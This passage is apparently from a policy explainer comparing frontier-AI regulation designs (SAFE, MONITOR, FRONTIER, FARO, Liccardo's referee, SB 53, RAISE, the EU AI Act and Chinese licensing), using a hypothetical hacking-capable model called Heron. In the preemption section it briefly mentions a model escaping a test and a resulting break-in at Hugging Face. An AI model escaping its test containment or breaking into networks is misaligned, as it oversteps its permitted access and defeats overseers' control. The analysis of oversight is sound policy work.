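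*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, suggests that FINRA is better at recording misconduct than at ending it. About 7% of the advisers in the study had a misconduct record. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes the records. If FARO's audits stayed confidential, as Google wants, nobody could do a similar study of AI developers.

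Having few members would also make it harder for FARO to discipline them fairly. FINRA has 3,000 member firms, so it loses little fee income when it expels one. If five developers shared FARO's costs equally, expelling one would remove a fifth of its budget and force it to dismiss staff. A board of company executives could also be too lenient about a fault that all their companies shared, and too harsh when only one company was at fault, because the others would gain from a rival's punishment.

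The courts may limit such a body too. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm called Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Constitution restricts how far a private organisation can use government power without an official checking its work. So if Congress let FARO keep Heron off the market, it would probably have to give a public agency enough competent staff to review the decision quickly, even if industry paid for the testers.

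### A government referee

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, thinks both licences and fixed standards are a mistake. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Liccardo (2026) argues that nobody understands neural networks well enough to write rules that would contain their risks. He proposes rewarding the safest companies instead. CAISI would define the industry's best practice in a category such as cybersecurity and identify the models that meet it. Those models would earn a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability under state law for that kind of risk. As companies improved, CAISI would raise the standard.

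Nobody would stop Heron under this plan, but its developer would face lawsuits that a safer rival could avoid. Suppose it would cost $200 million to bring Heron up to best practice. If the developer expects state lawsuits and penalties to cost $300 million without the safe harbour, it will do the work. If it expects them to cost $50 million, it will release Heron as it is. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on how strict state law is. Liccardo expects the states to get stricter, which would give companies more reason to qualify.

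His plan adapts well to new technology because CAISI would compare each model with the best result so far and wouldn't have to predict what a safe model will look like in three years. But it grades companies only against each other. If the best model on the market got into 12 of the 40 networks, the referee would have to reward it, even though the testers think such a model is too dangerous to sell.

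A safe harbour also shifts losses from AI companies to the people and institutions harmed. A hospital that suffers an attack involving a protected model can't recover its costs, however large, under state law for that category of risk. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring companies to pay into a compensation fund in return for protection.

Liccardo's main argument against regulators also applies to his referee. If tests are too unreliable to show which models are safe enough to sell, they are probably too unreliable to show which developers deserve immunity. He accepts that no law will eliminate the risk and that much more research on testing is needed. His best reply would be that a referee's mistake does less damage than a regulator's, because a model wrongly refused a safe harbour can still be sold. But wrongly granting one is more serious, since it removes a careless company's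 reason to improve.

The table shows what would happen with Heron under each design and, for comparison, under California's current law. "Ordinary law" means that victims would have to sue under the general rules on negligence and similar wrongs.

| Design | Who wrote the test | Who ran it | Who can stop release | Who sees the result | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Officials and the developer | The developer, if Heron acted against its intentions |
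| MONITOR Act | Verifiers, within the regulator's system | Independent verifiers | Regulator, by refusing approval | Verifiers, the regulator and the developer | Ordinary law |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Developer and verifiers, with no binding federal standard | Independent verifiers | Government, case by case | Verifiers, the regulator and the developer | Ordinary law |
| FARO | Developer | Developer, with a yearly audit of its process | Mainly the developer, by not certifying | FARO, the auditors and the developer | Ordinary law |
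| Liccardo's referee | CAISI, from the industry's best practice | CAISI | Developer only | CAISI and the developer; the public may learn who qualifies | The developer under state law, because Heron missed the safe harbour |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Developer only | The public gets the developer's summary | Ordinary law |

### What the states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish their safety framework and a summary of their risk assessments for each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody could die or be seriously hurt. The law protects staff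 who report dangers.

California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation. That is a trivial sum for a business like OpenAI, though the embarrassment might hurt it more. Heron's developer could lawfully release the model as long as it had followed its framework and described the risks honestly.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois's legislature passed its own frontier bill, SB 315, shortly before two members of the U.S. House released a draft national law in June 2026.

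These laws are good at getting companies to put their promises in writing. But they don't give states a way to test whether those promises are adequate, and few states could afford a laboratory to do it. The laws therefore divide the powers very unevenly. The public can read the standard, but the developer still writes it, runs the test and decides whether to release the model.

### The fight over preemption

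A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. The companies' best argument for preemption is that a frontier model is a single product. Heron can't have one level of hacking skill in Illinois and another in Texas, so if two states set conflicting rules, the stricter one may in practice govern the whole country. If the stricter rule were California's, Californians would decide how much risk people in Ohio must accept, or how long they must wait for a useful model.

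The states' best argument for keeping their own rules is that Congress keeps proposing to remove them without agreeing on federal ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, says the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI because it fears the effect on AI's development.

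In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a draft called the Great American AI Act. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on LessWrong, describes its terms. For three years, states couldn't enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate what happens after a model's release, such as deepfakes. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo twice-yearly audits by licensed verifiers. Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and Trahan wrote that the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to join.

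Both halves of the trade drew criticism. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Dividing state and federal authority at a model's release, though seemingly tidy, gives the federal government authority over escapes from tests, such as the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the June draft, a state that wanted to require better-sealed tests would have had to wait three years, even if the federal audits turned out to be superficial.

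Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act the following month as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November Trahan released a revised bill without him, though she says they are still talking. Her revision leaves stronger state laws in place, as do SAFE and MONITOR. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift, and Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling".

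In September three senators were negotiating a different bargain, a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms from a Reuters report. Developers would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The senators hadn't agreed on who would run the tests or how much power the government would have, and they hadn't published a text.

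Heron's developer might prefer the Senate's terms to SAFE's, even though both allow the government to stop the model. Under the Senate's terms, it would have to satisfy only one authority and could argue its case before a judge, while under SAFE it would have to answer to both the federal government and California. Overriding SB 53 would be a good exchange for the public if it got a federal agency that can test Heron and stop it, but not if it got only a duty of care that nobody enforces until after a catastrophe.

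Even a good exchange can leave a gap in regulation if the timing is wrong. If Congress suspended state laws for three years on the day it passed a bill, but the federal duties began 18 months later, as most of SAFE's would, companies would spend half of the three years under neither. Congress could avoid this by suspending each state rule only when a federal rule on the same subject takes effect. Under the broadly similar approach that OpenAI favours and calls "reverse federalism", Congress would first write the main state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Anthropic would accept preemption only by a federal law at least as strong as its own plan.

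### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act, which already sets binding rules for frontier models, leaves most of the testing to companies but gives public officials the power to stop a model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect its weights and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil-society groups helped draft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Heron's developer would run its own test and wouldn't need a licence, but the Commission could demand access to the model, fine the company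 up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or order it to withdraw Heron from Europe. It is too soon to say how well this division works, and the public won't see most of the companies' detailed safety reports.

China comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The technical standard for these assessments, published in 2024, lists 31 risks, beginning with content that threatens the state or the socialist system. The company tests its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse. The government has approved hundreds of services this way, so a state can review many models without halting the industry. But the standard covers what a model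 may tell people far more than its skill at breaking into networks, and the rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. Heron might pass if it handled political questions carefully. Chinese campaigners can't safely argue in public that the government is testing for the wrong thing, which is a warning about licensing in any country where critics can't challenge the licensor.

### Where advocates and the public come in

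American regulators normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments. The July version of FRONTIER used this procedure, so the Center for AI Safety could have argued that the minimum requirements were too weak. A court could have struck down a rule if the regulator had ignored a serious objection. Companies can comment too, and they usually send more evidence. SAFE's sponsors have invited experts and safety leaders to comment on their draft. This invitation helps organised advocates more than it helps a nurse whose hospital might lose its records.

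Independent verification could give some advocates a more powerful role. If a regulator licensed a nonprofit such as METR, people who work on AI risks professionally would run tests with legal force. But those who wanted to test would probably have to stop campaigning, because a group that had publicly called for a ban on models like Heron could hardly present itself as a neutral judge of Heron.

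Google's plan gives outsiders the smallest role, because companies would sit on FARO's board and the public wouldn't see the audits. FINRA is more open, since its rules require more public members than industry members on its board, and Congress could require the same of FARO. Under Liccardo's plan, voters would have some influence through the state laws that make a safe harbour worth having, but juries would no longer decide state-law claims against the companies that qualified.

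None of this settles who chose Heron's limit of 10 networks, a choice that depends on how much damage people are willing to risk. Under SAFE, the public could help decide how much risk to accept when the government writes the standard. Congress could require the Commerce Department to consult a citizens' assembly first and to explain publicly any decision to allow more risk than the assembly would. FRONTIER has no binding federal standard for an assembly to influence, so the assembly could only send its answer to each developer and hope the developer follows it.
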